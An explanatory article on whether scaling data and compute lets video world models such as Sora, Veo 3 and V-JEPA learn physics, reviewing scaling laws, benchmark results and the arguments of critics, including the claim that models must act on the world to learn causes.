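# Scaling Video World Models: Does More Data and Compute Produce an Understanding of the Physical World?

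## Video world models and what scaling them means

A world model is a learned system that represents the state of an environment and predicts how it will change. A video world model is trained mainly on video and usually produces its predictions as video frames. Researchers build these systems to create film footage and game-like environments, to train robots, and to simulate rare situations for self-driving cars. The scaling hypothesis for video is the claim that larger models, more video and more computing power will give these systems an understanding of physical objects and events without any change of method. Some researchers and laboratories expect this to work, while others think the method itself prevents it.

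A video world model might have to predict what happens to a cup sliding toward the edge of a table. Each frame shows the cup's shape, colour and position, but what happens next also depends on its speed, whether it is ceramic or plastic, and whether a rug lies on the floor just outside the picture. The facts that determine what happens next, visible or not, make up the state of the scene. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a world model into observations (here, the frames), the state that the model infers from them, and the dynamics, the rule that turns one state into the next. The dynamics can be written as S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t)), where S(t) is the state at time t and A(t) is any action at that moment, such as a hand reaching out to catch the cup.

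The idea of a world model predates machine learning. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry a working model of the world in their minds and use it to try out actions in advance. The term has since been applied to very different systems, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, found no consensus on what it covers. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the term often has a narrow meaning, which Zidan, Pan and colleagues give in *World Models* (2026) as a learned function from the current state and action to the next state, together with a predictor of the reward. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) excludes text-to-video generation, on the ground that a text prompt gives the model no environment to perceive. The broader usage includes video generators, however well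 or badly they model the world.

Some video world models predict an abstract representation of missing or future video instead of its pixels. The AI researcher Yann LeCun advocates this approach, called latent prediction, under the name JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). The scaling hypothesis mostly concerns models that generate frames.

### How a latent video diffusion model works

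Most current video generators are latent video diffusion models, which compress video into a smaller numerical form and learn to turn random noise into plausible video in that form. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes driving-video models trained at the French company Valeo. These models are a convenient example because their recipe is simple and their sizes are public.

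A separate network, the encoder, first compresses the video. A clip of 25 frames, each 320 by 416 pixels with three colour values per pixel, contains just under 10 million numbers. The encoder reduces it to an array of about 233,000 numbers, roughly 43 times fewer. The first frame has its own slot in this array, and each of the six later slots covers four frames. A matching decoder turns such arrays back into pixels. The compression loses some detail, and if that includes a hairline crack in the cup, no later step can recover it.

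Then comes the noise. Call the compressed clip x₁ and draw an array of random numbers of the same shape, x₀. Pick a number t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the clean clip at t = 1. The main network receives the mixture, the value of t and a condition, which may be a line of text or, in the Valeo models' basic form, the first frame of the video. It outputs an estimate of the direction from the noise to the clip, x₁ − x₀. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the true direction, over millions of clips and newly sampled noise. The prediction loss is the same error measured on videos held out from training.

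This straight-line version is called flow matching. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a reformulation of the earlier diffusion method, often with a simpler objective, and people in the field commonly call both "diffusion".

The network has to learn different things at different noise levels. When t is close to 1, the cup is already visible in the mixture, and the network mostly has to fill in texture and sharpen edges. When t is close to 0, almost nothing of the clip remains, so a good output depends on the opening frame and on what tends to follow frames like it. Knowing that unsupported cups fall would help most when t is close to 0.

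To generate a video, the network starts from new noise at t = 0, outputs a direction, moves the array a small step that way, and repeats until t reaches 1. The decoder then produces the frames. A rollout is a video that a model generates forward from a given start. Different noise gives a different rollout from the same first frame.

The training objective is a squared error over an array of numbers, with no term for gravity, solidity or breakage. If a model trained this way comes to represent gravity, it does so because that lowers the error.

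### Whole clips, step-by-step generation and user control

In the basic design, the model generates all the frames together. Each part of the clip can draw on every other part, including later ones, so the frame with the broken cup can influence the frame in which the cup begins to tip. Wang and colleagues compare this to rendering and contrast it with forecasting, where the future has to follow from the past. Joint generation also fixes the clip's length in advance, which *Wonder* (2026) points out is unsuitable for interactive control and for rollouts of unlimited length.

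Autoregressive generation produces video piece by piece, each conditioned on those before it. A piece may be one frame or a short chunk, and a diffusion process can generate each one. Later pieces cannot influence earlier ones, and the video can continue indefinitely. However, errors accumulate because each piece builds on the errors in earlier ones. For this reason, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, consider autoregressive generation generally harder than generating an entire video at once.

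Most video generators also differ from the textbook world model in the equation above, which passes a compact state from one moment to the next. Wang and colleagues note that most generators have no such variable and use the history of frames instead. If the cup rolls behind a teapot, a model with an explicit state could keep an entry for the cup while it is out of sight. A typical video generator has a record of the cup only in the earlier frames, which help only as long as the model can still access them and uses them. Some newer designs add a memory or a compact state to address this.

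A passive video generator takes all its instructions at the start and returns a finished clip. OpenAI's Sora, the subject of *Sora 2 is here* (2025), worked this way; it has been unavailable since April 2026. An interactive model accepts actions throughout, as in Google DeepMind's Genie series, the latest of which is *Genie 4*. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the interactive case as a probability distribution over the next observation, given the history so far, the user's latest action and any extra conditions such as text. Such a model has to generate video as it goes because the user's later actions aren't known at the start.

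The type of input a model receives also affects what its videos can show about its understanding of physics. Wang and colleagues ask whether an apple falls in a generated video because the model has captured the physics of the scene or because the prompt told it to. A prompt such as "a cup slides off a table and shatters" states the outcome, but a model given only a photograph of the cup in motion has to predict it.

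### What gets scaled, and what a scaling law says

Scaling a video model means increasing its parameters, training video and compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and their count is the usual measure of model size. For the amount of video, Besnier and colleagues distinguish the hours of distinct footage from training exposure, which is the number of clips the model processes, including repeats. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, often measured in petaflop-days (PF-days). One PF-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Compute rises with both model size and exposure, so with fixed compute, a larger model processes fewer clips.

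A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to one of these quantities. The basic form is a power law:

error ≈ a·C^(−b)

Here C is compute, and a is the error at one unit of compute, so its value depends on the unit. The exponent b sets how quickly the error falls, so much of the practical case for or against scaling depends on it. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope −b. If b were 0.1, for example, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 21 percent, and halving the error would take 1,024 times the compute. If b were 0.5, halving the error would take four times the compute.

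Researchers usually add a floor to the power law, a loss that remains however large the model, exposure or compute becomes. Besnier and colleagues fit L = L₀ + A·x^(−α), where x is any one of those three quantities, L₀ is the floor, and A and α correspond to a and b. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used an equivalent formula for video, images and text in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They call the floor the irreducible loss and the rest, which follows the plain power law above, the reducible loss. Part of any video is unpredictable from what came before, such as the exact pattern of the shards or the shake of the camera, and no model can remove that part of the error. When only one quantity grows, the floor may instead reflect the limits set by the others. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) says that with unlimited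 training the loss still depends on model size, and that only when both grow without limit does it approach the entropy of the training data, a measure of their inherent unpredictability.

A scaling law for prediction loss is a narrower claim than the scaling hypothesis. The loss is an average over the whole compressed clip, and the cup may take up one percent of the picture and fall for half a second, so the average can improve just because the wallpaper got sharper. Henighan and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that the last small reductions in loss may carry much of the meaning in an image or video. Researchers still have to test separately whether that includes physics.

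Post-training also makes the effect of scale harder to isolate. Laboratories often follow the main training run with this further training, which uses chosen examples or rewards. If a model handles cups better after being rewarded for handling them, the improvement is real, but it is weak evidence that scale alone would have produced it.

### Looking right and being right

*From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) uses the term "visual conflation" for the mistake of taking realistic video as proof that a model has grasped physical cause and effect. A generated cup can have a convincing glaze, shadow and motion blur and still sink through the table. The paper separates perceptual errors, such as a blurred texture or inconsistent lighting, from dynamical ones, such as a glass that shatters before it hits anything. A plastic cup that breaks like china is harder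 to spot than that glass, because the video would be realistic if the cup were china.

People who say that video models are getting better at physics may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. The weakest claim is that the videos look better. Testing this doesn't require knowing what would really have happened, because people or a vision-language model (VLM, a system that takes images or video and answers in text) only rate how natural a clip seems.

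A stronger claim is that the predictions are more accurate. To test this, a researcher starts the model from real footage and compares its rollout with the real continuation, checking, for example, whether the cup leaves the table at the right moment and lands in the right place. Where chance plays a large part, as with the shards, no single rollout should be expected to match, so it is fairer to check whether many rollouts show the real range of outcomes in about the right proportions.

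The strongest claim is that the model has an understanding that carries over to new cases. Accurate predictions on familiar scenes do not establish this, since a model trained on thousands of videos of falling cups could do well by reproducing the usual sequence. The test has to use either cases outside the range of the training data (out-of-distribution) or a minimal pair, which is two nearly identical starting scenes with different true outcomes. For example, a cup at rest on the edge of a table stays put if slightly less than half its weight is over the edge, but tips and falls if slightly more than half is. A model that has only learned how cup videos usually go may well predict the same outcome for both.

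A model can have either of these properties without the other. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that a model may infer the state it needs for a decision and still render it badly. Researchers test for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. A probe might detect the cup's speed in those activations even when the cup moves incorrectly in the generated video.

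Much of the argument over scaling concerns object permanence, counting and long-run consistency. Object permanence means that an object continues to exist, with the same properties, while it is hidden. A cup that rolls behind a teapot should come out the other side as the same cup. Counting means showing the right number of objects and keeping to it, so that three cups are still three after a hand shuffles them. Long-run consistency means that the generated scene does not drift, which is to change gradually without anything in the scene causing it. For example, a kitchen might have gained a second window by the time the camera turns back to it.

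## The case that scale will be enough

OpenAI made the best-known statement of the scaling hypothesis for video on 15 February 2024, when it introduced its video generator Sora. Its report *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) described continued scaling as a promising path to "highly-capable simulators of the physical and digital world".

The direct evidence about compute was a set of sample videos. OpenAI's researchers generated the same clip at a base amount of training compute, at 4 times that amount and at 32 times, keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed. Quality improved markedly with more compute. Because training compute was the main difference between the samples, this is a cleaner comparison than most later ones. But OpenAI gave no score for the samples, so viewers could only judge them by eye, and it withheld the model's size and other details.

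OpenAI's larger claim was that Sora had emergent abilities, which appear in a large model although nobody trained it for them specifically. When the camera moved in Sora's videos, people and scenery moved consistently in three dimensions. Sora could often, though not always, keep track of people and objects that were hidden or out of frame. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger left bite marks. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora rendered the game and controlled the player at the same time. OpenAI had not built in anything specific to objects or 3D space, and called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale".

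OpenAI also listed failures. Sora got the physics of shattering glass wrong, objects appeared from nowhere, long clips became incoherent, and food did not always change when someone ate it. Microsoft's developer documentation for Sora gives bite marks on a cookie as an example of what the model has difficulty generating. A model can show eating correctly in one clip and fail in another, so a demonstration clip proves that a model can produce something but is little evidence of how often it does.

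### What became of Sora

OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024. The research model could generate a minute of video, but the *Sora System Card* gives a limit of 20 seconds for the product. Sora 2 followed in September 2025. OpenAI called the first Sora the "GPT-1 moment" for video and said that Sora 2 might be the "GPT-3.5 moment", referring to the language model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI's main physical example was a missed basketball shot. In earlier models the ball might teleport to the hoop because the prompt asked for a basket, while in Sora 2 it rebounded off the backboard.

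The Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 its downloads had fallen 45 percent. In March OpenAI announced that it would close the app, and it did so on 26 April. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora was using a lot of compute while the leading AI companies were short of it. A planned $1 billion investment from Disney fell through. The research team continued to work on world simulation for robotics. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring the app back.

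The closure is weak evidence about whether scaling works, since a model can improve steadily and still lose money. It does show how expensive the hypothesis is to pursue, because a company that believed in scaling video decided, at least for a while, that its processors were more valuable for other work.

### The argument

Bill Peebles, who headed the Sora team, gave a fuller version of the reasoning in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, after the release of Sora 2. He thinks that a model has to develop an internal representation of how the world works in order to predict well, and that this representation becomes more robust as compute grows. His reasoning is that a model trained to predict millions of different videos can't memorise them all, and most of the scenes it is later given will be new. But the videos all come from the same world, in which cups are solid and fall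 when nothing holds them up, so the model can reduce its error by representing those facts.

The precedent is language models, which train by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). As they grew, they became able to translate, write code and solve mathematics problems without being trained for each task separately. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that video could play a similar role for the physical world, because it carries information that is hard to put into words. Some researchers go further and hold that next-token prediction gives language models an internal model of the world. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, which is sceptical of this theory, lists the evidence the theory's proponents cite, including benchmark scores and the tendency of large models to converge on similar internal representations.

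The precedent of language models may not transfer to video. The roboticist Sergey Levine subtitled a June 2025 essay "Why language models succeeded where video models failed" (Levine, in *Learning and Control*). A sentence about a falling cup mostly describes the cup because its writer chose what to include, whereas most of a video of the fall shows the surrounding kitchen.

Peebles concedes that video has less "intelligence per bit" than text, but there is so much more of it that he finds it hard to imagine running out. In *Beyond Language*, Midha and Song (2024) estimate that the video used to train one commercial model, Luma's Dream Machine, was equivalent to hundreds of trillions of language tokens. Text is running short, which The Decoder reported as one reason researchers at Meta and New York University want to train models on more than language.

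A model can also learn to predict the next frame without human labels, because the video itself contains the right answer. Generators that take text prompts need a caption for every training clip, but OpenAI trained a separate model to write the captions.

The last part of the argument comes from the history of AI. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote that general methods that exploit more compute eventually beat systems built around human knowledge, a pattern he called "the bitter lesson." Chess programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat those that relied on human strategy, and something similar happened in speech recognition and computer vision. Song, Luma's chief scientist, applies the lesson to generative models. On this view, researchers who build rules about gravity or solid objects into a video model are probably wasting effort, because a larger model will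 learn them from the data.

Yet Peebles gives Sora's design some of the credit. He calls the diffusion transformer, the type of network Sora uses, a "really powerful inductive bias for video". An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model's design. He thinks object permanence is possible because the network can relate every part of a clip to every other part. He also says that object permanence emerged only above some critical amount of compute. These explanations can both be true, but then "purely phenomena of scale" is too strong, because the same compute in a different design might not have produced object permanence.

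### What Veo 3 could do without special training

The most extensive evidence for the language-model analogy comes from Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested whether the company's video generator, Veo 3, could do tasks from instructions alone, without specific training for them. They gave the model an opening image and a text prompt, and it returned an eight-second video. They generated 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and 7 that they measured more systematically.

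The researchers made twelve videos for each of the 62 tasks and counted how many succeeded. They took any success as a sign that the model had the ability, and a success rate near 100 percent as a sign that it was reliable. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts at sharpening blurred photographs, but in only 1 of 12 at popping numbered bubbles in order.

The physical tasks gave mixed results. Veo 3 showed a glass sphere rolling through a room, with the view through it correctly inverted, in 11 of 12 videos. Objects fell properly in 6 of 12, both on Earth and on the Moon. The buoyancy test is more informative than most because the prompt said only that a hand lets go of the object, not whether the object should sink or float. The model was right in 7 of 12 videos for a bottle cap and in 10 of 12 for a rock. In the task of getting a walnut out of an aquarium, the person in the video succeeded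 with a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but in all but one of those, something passed through the glass.

Some cases failed outright. A dropped glass did not break, and it set itself upright after landing. Two colliding objects paused on contact, then moved as if an invisible force were pushing them together. A golf ball went into a vase whose neck was too narrow for it.

Veo 3 was compared with other systems, including its predecessor, Veo 2, on the seven measured tasks. On several tasks, the score is the best of ten attempts.

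| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | Outline the edges in 50 photographs | Veo 3 scored 0.77 out of 1 (best of ten); the best specialised system scores 0.90 |
| Segmentation | Cover each object with a flat colour | Veo 3 scored 0.74 out of 1 (best of ten), about level with Google's image editor Nano Banana at 0.73 |
| Object extraction | Line up between one and nine animals, keeping the number right | Veo 3 reached up to 93% (best of ten); Veo 2 was near chance |
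| Image editing | Make one requested change and no others | Veo 3 preserved detail well, but unrequested motion was a problem |
| Mazes | Move a circle to the goal without crossing a wall | On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 solved 78% and Veo 2 solved 14% (best of ten) |
| Symmetry | Mirror a pattern with every cell correct | Veo 3 was far ahead of Veo 2 and Nano Banana |
| Visual analogies | Apply the change shown in one pair of objects to a new object | Veo 3 could handle colour and size; both Veo models were below chance on reflection and rotation |

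Best-of-ten scores can make a model seem more reliable than it is. A model with a one-in-seven chance of solving any given maze on each try would solve about 79 percent of them within ten tries. In the animal task, random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69 percent of the time, so 93 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the improvement over Veo 2 is large in both tasks.

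None of the seven measured tasks tests physics, which Wiedemer and colleagues left to existing benchmarks. Their evidence on physical understanding is therefore the number of successes in twelve attempts. Six successes in twelve is compatible with a true success rate of about 25 to 75 percent.

"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" treats Veo 3's scores as a lower bound, because a better prompt might reveal an ability that the tested prompt did not. Across ten wordings of the symmetry task on random patterns, the model's success rate on a single attempt ranged from 4 to 68 percent. A failure with one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

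Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite prompts before the video model receives them. The researchers think the language model probably solved some tasks itself, such as the sudoku. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that a language model on its own could not reliably find the answer from the image.

### What a better product shows about scale

Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024 and Veo 3 in May 2025. Wiedemer and colleagues take the improvement between them as a sign of rapid progress, and think machine vision may be approaching its own "GPT-3 moment". The improvement is good evidence that Veo 2's failures weren't permanent limits of video generation. Veo 3 can often solve a small maze that Veo 2 couldn't, for example, so a list of current failures is a poor guide to what the method can eventually do.

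Veo 3's improvement over the earlier version is much weaker evidence for scale. The study doesn't give the model size, amount of training video or compute for either version. Google may have made Veo 3 larger, but it may also have improved the design, the captions, the selection of videos or the post-training. Even if scale were the whole explanation, comparing two versions would not show whether the improvement would continue or level off. Separating these causes requires experiments that keep the method fixed and vary only size, data or compute.

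Wiedemer and colleagues also point out that success kept rising with the number of attempts, with no sign of a plateau at ten. They suggest generating many videos and using an automatic checker, either to choose among them or to provide rewards in post-training. That could work well for mazes, where a simple program can detect whether the circle crossed a wall, but a checker for videos of a falling cup would need an accurate model of how cups fall.

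### Scale alone, or scale with changes

Few people now argue that scale alone is enough. Peebles comes closest. He says that each tenfold increase in compute brings new abilities with very limited changes to the data and the approach, and that he wouldn't be surprised if video alone were enough to build a general-purpose world simulator. But when interviewers asked whether Sora 2 was purely a product of scale, he said the team had spent a long time on basic research into generative models and had carefully chosen the mix of training video. When OpenAI announced Sora 2, it called the model "validation" that further scaling on video would bring the company closer to simulating reality, but it also named post-training, alongside pre-training, as something to master.

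Runway, a company that makes video tools for film and advertising, has held a related view since before Sora. *Introducing General World Models* (2023) described the company's Gen-2 generator as a very early and limited world model that had developed some understanding of physics and motion. It listed consistent maps of an environment and realistic human behaviour as unsolved problems. According to *Our Research*, Runway now expects models that work mainly in video, supplemented by text and audio, to become the next paradigm of computing. In September 2026 it released a preview of GWM Worlds 2, which lets users steer a generated world in real time. Runway's view relies on video as the main material but allows for changes of method.

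Others say the method has to change. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT sees video generation as an exciting route to robots that can act in the physical world. But in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, he says that a transformer trained only to predict the next pixels soon produces images that look like noise. His group developed a different training method, Diffusion Forcing, to deal with this. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) trains on text, images, video and 3D data together and combines them in a shared spatial context. In NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, the model trains first on video and then on actions.

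In a lecture at Stanford, Shane Gu, one of the researchers on the Veo study, treated passive prediction as only the first of three levels of world modelling (Gu, 2026). The second is learning from data that the model actively seeks out, and the third is acting on the world to make it more predictable. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models a key stepping stone to artificial general intelligence because AI agents can train inside them, but this reason doesn't depend on whether scale alone can produce a good world model.

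Most of these people reject the scaling hypothesis because it rules out a change of method, but nearly all of them expect much of the progress to come from scale.

### Does accurate prediction require the right causes?

The weakest step in the argument is the first, that a model must represent the causes of events to predict them well. Astronomy offers a counterexample. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its position very accurately without having heard of gravity. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For a single planet orbiting a star undisturbed, the two accounts give the same predictions, so training a model only to predict such orbits would not favor Newton's account over Kepler's.

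In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on planetary orbits. It learned to predict them accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then tested it with an "inductive bias probe", which gives a model a small amount of new information and examines how it extrapolates. The model's extrapolations about the forces on the planets did not follow Newton's law, as they should have if it had learned Newtonian mechanics. The best-fitting equation they found for its force predictions was nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data.

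So accurate prediction requires only some rule that works on the cases in the data, and often more than one rule will do.

A defender of scaling can reply that orbits are unusually narrow training data. Ordinary video contains thrown balls, swinging doors and spilled milk. A model would need a great many shortcuts to handle each separately, and one account of gravity that covered them all would be simpler. This reply is reasonable, and an experiment on orbits can't refute it, but it relies more on the variety of the data than on the size of the model. A larger network has more room for separate shortcuts, so adding parameters could even make it less likely to learn the common cause.

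*From Kepler to Newton* examines why the orbit model failed and finds that inductive biases guide which world model a transformer learns. This supports the people who want to combine scale with other changes. It also suggests testing whether a model has learned Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law in a case where the two give different predictions, such as when a second star passes close to the planet.

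## The case that predicting pixels at larger scale will not be enough

Critics of the scaling hypothesis disagree about what is wrong with it. Yann LeCun and his collaborators think pixels are the wrong thing to predict. Some researchers think a model has to act on the world as well as watch it, and others want it to keep an explicit record of objects and their physical properties. These positions overlap, but their supporters sometimes reject one another's models as firmly as they reject video generators.

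### Pixels as the wrong target

In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun asked why AI systems that can write code and win mathematics olympiads can't clear a dinner table or handle continuous data such as video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper LeCun co-wrote at Meta, attributes part of the problem to pixel prediction. In a video of a ball crossing a field, a model can predict the ball's path but not the precise location of each blade of grass. Because the loss is averaged over the whole picture, a larger model may use its extra capacity trying to predict the grass.

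Latent prediction lets the model leave the grass out. LeCun's group trains its V-JEPA models (the V stands for video) in five steps:

1. The training program cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and hides many of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors, which are lists of numbers.
3. A second encoder processes the whole clip, so it also produces vectors for the hidden blocks. These are the targets. Its parameters are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's.
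4. A predictor network takes the visible blocks' vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and outputs a guess at each target.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to shrink the gap between guess and target.

Training minimises ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁, the sum of absolute differences over the hidden blocks. Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the full clip, Δ is the positions of the hidden blocks, P is the predictor, E is the encoder and Ē is the averaged copy of E.

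V-JEPA doesn't turn its vectors back into frames, so unlike a latent video diffusion model, it doesn't have to keep enough detail to rebuild the picture. If two cups break into different patterns of shards, the encoder can give both the same vector, and then failing to predict the pattern doesn't increase the predictor's error.

An encoder that is free to drop detail could drop all of it and give every clip the same vector. Prediction would then be perfect but useless, a failure researchers call collapse. The slowly updated second encoder is meant to help prevent this.

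#### Does latent prediction produce intuitive physics?

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) uses a test borrowed from research on infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. The model receives two nearly identical videos. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both but comes out again in only one. At each moment the model predicts vectors for the next frames, and its "surprise" is the distance between those and the vectors of the actual frames. The model gets the pair right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 percent.

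V-JEPA scored 98 percent on IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated scenes, 66 percent on a second simulated set, and 62 percent on filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, which predicts hidden pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did the vision-language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

That contrast is weaker evidence against pixel prediction than it looks, because V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also had different training data, and VideoMAEv2 is not a modern video generator. Garrido and colleagues say that their results don't rule out physical understanding in pixel-prediction models. V-JEPA itself did well on object permanence, continuous motion and constant shape, but it did not do significantly better than an untrained network on tests involving collisions or solid objects passing through each other.

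The results on scale are mixed too. Larger models tended to score higher, but one with only 115 million parameters scored more than 85 percent on IntPhys. Size mattered more when the task was harder. When the model had to judge single videos instead of comparing pairs, the medium-sized network had an error rate of 40 percent on object permanence and the large one had 19 percent, compared with 24 percent for people.

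The amount of distinct video made little difference. Garrido and colleagues trained models on subsets of a collection of online tutorials, from the full 15 years of footage down to 128 hours, and the model trained on the smallest subset still scored above 70 percent on every IntPhys property. Every model processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, repeating footage as needed, so this comparison does not measure the effect of compute. The kind of video mattered a lot, since models trained only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

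*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test on IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural hiding places for objects. People score 96 percent on it.

| Model | Predicts | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Vectors | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
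| V-JEPA 2 | Vectors | About 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| V-JEPA | Vectors | Up to 472 hours from cameras on children's heads | 50% |
| VideoMAE | Pixels | The same children's footage | 53% |

Neither the prediction target (pixels or latent representations) nor the amount of video made a noticeable difference on IntPhys 2. A model with about twice the parameters, trained on thousands of times more footage, did no better. The 98 percent score on IntPhys is therefore poor evidence that latent prediction has solved intuitive physics, and the failure on IntPhys 2 is as much evidence against scaling latent prediction as against scaling pixel prediction.

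#### Planning with V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA

LeCun's side accepts scaling but disputes what should be scaled. Assran and colleagues increased V-JEPA's training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, which raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1.0 point. Increasing the model from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5 points, and training it longer added 0.8. With sharper and longer clips, the total gain was 4.0 points. These tasks test the recognition of objects and actions, so the gains don't show that scale improved the model's understanding of physics.

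The robot experiments provide more distinctive evidence. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, with the arm's movements as an extra input. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, receives a photograph of the goal, predicts the vectors that would follow from many candidate movements, and makes the movement whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It then receives a new camera image and replans. The researchers also adapted an early version of NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos, which had been trained on 20 million hours of video, to the same robot dataset and compared V-JEPA 2-AC with it.

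| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |

With ten trials per task, the differences in placing objects are too large to be luck. But V-JEPA 2-AC was fast enough to consider ten times as many candidate actions at each step, so its advantage may come as much from speed as from a better model of physics. The researchers also helped it by supplying photographs of two intermediate stages for picking and placing, and by manually trying several camera positions until they found one that worked.

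*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026; from New York University, LeCun's company AMI Labs and other institutions) stacks several latent predictors to plan further ahead, each looking twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. Its first predicted state becomes the goal for the next level down, and so on to the bottom level, which outputs the robot's actions.

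One test of H-JEPA used Visual AntMaze, a simulation in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. The model reached the goal in 18 percent of tasks with one level, 39 percent with two, 73 percent with three and 63 percent with four. Probes of the trained model showed that the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead. LeCun argues for this kind of selective forgetting, and it seems to have helped, since a version whose levels all used the same vectors did only about half as well as H-JEPA with three levels.

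The improvement came from a change of method in a small simulated world, so it is evidence for the hierarchy, not against larger video generators. It also did not carry over to Push-T, a task in which the system pushes a T-shaped block. The three-level model did badly there, probably because the recordings were too short to supply enough training examples. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) kept trained hierarchies fixed and improved the planner. With four levels, success rose as high as 88.7 percent in AntMaze but stayed at about 1 percent or lower on Push-T.

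A more serious problem appeared when Zhang and colleagues moved to real robot video in which the room changed between recordings. The encoder kept the identity of the room, which is easy to predict, and discarded the robot arm. Planning performance fell to zero. They fixed this with an extra training term that requires the model to infer the robot's action from two successive states. Latent prediction alone can discard important details because they are hard to predict.

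#### The reply from the scaling side

Pixel prediction is safer in this respect, because a model that has to reproduce the whole picture can't leave out the arm. A diffusion model also only has to generate a plausible field of grass, not predict where each blade is, and the error due to chance is part of the irreducible loss. Learning what plausible grass looks like takes capacity, but a larger model has more of it.

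Tsinghua IIIS's announcement of a research talk, *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026), goes further and presents large-scale text-to-video generation as a route to general visual intelligence. The speaker's system, GenCeption, builds on a trained video generator to perform other visual tasks. By contrast, *InternVideo-Next* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to reconstruct pixels have trouble converging, so researchers outside LeCun's circle also see problems with pixel prediction. Neither result settles whether the extra detail a generator predicts interferes with learning physics. Testing this would require two models of the same size, trained on the same video, with one predicting pixels and the other predicting vectors. The two models trained on the children's footage come closest to this comparison, and both scored near chance.

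### Watching without acting

Some critics would also object to latent prediction, at least when the model learns from video alone. They argue that a model can learn which events occur together by watching, but learns which event causes which by acting.

Suppose a model trains on 100 videos of a room with a button, a lamp and a fan. In 60 of them someone presses the button, the lamp comes on, and a second later the fan starts. In the other 40 nobody presses the button, and both stay off. Two accounts of the room fit every video:

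- **Separate wires.** The button turns on the lamp and, after a delay, the fan.
- **Light sensor.** The button turns on only the lamp, and a sensor starts the fan when it detects the light.

Both accounts give every video the same probability, so a model could reach the lowest possible prediction loss with either. A million more videos of the same kind would not help. The way to find out is to unscrew the bulb and press the button. With separate wires the fan starts, and with a sensor it doesn't:

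P(fan starts | button pressed, do(lamp off)) = 1 with separate wires, 0 with a sensor

The term "do(lamp off)" means forcing the lamp to stay off, rather than just observing that it is off. A robot with a model of the first kind would be wrong about what happens after the bulb burns out, even though all its earlier predictions were right.

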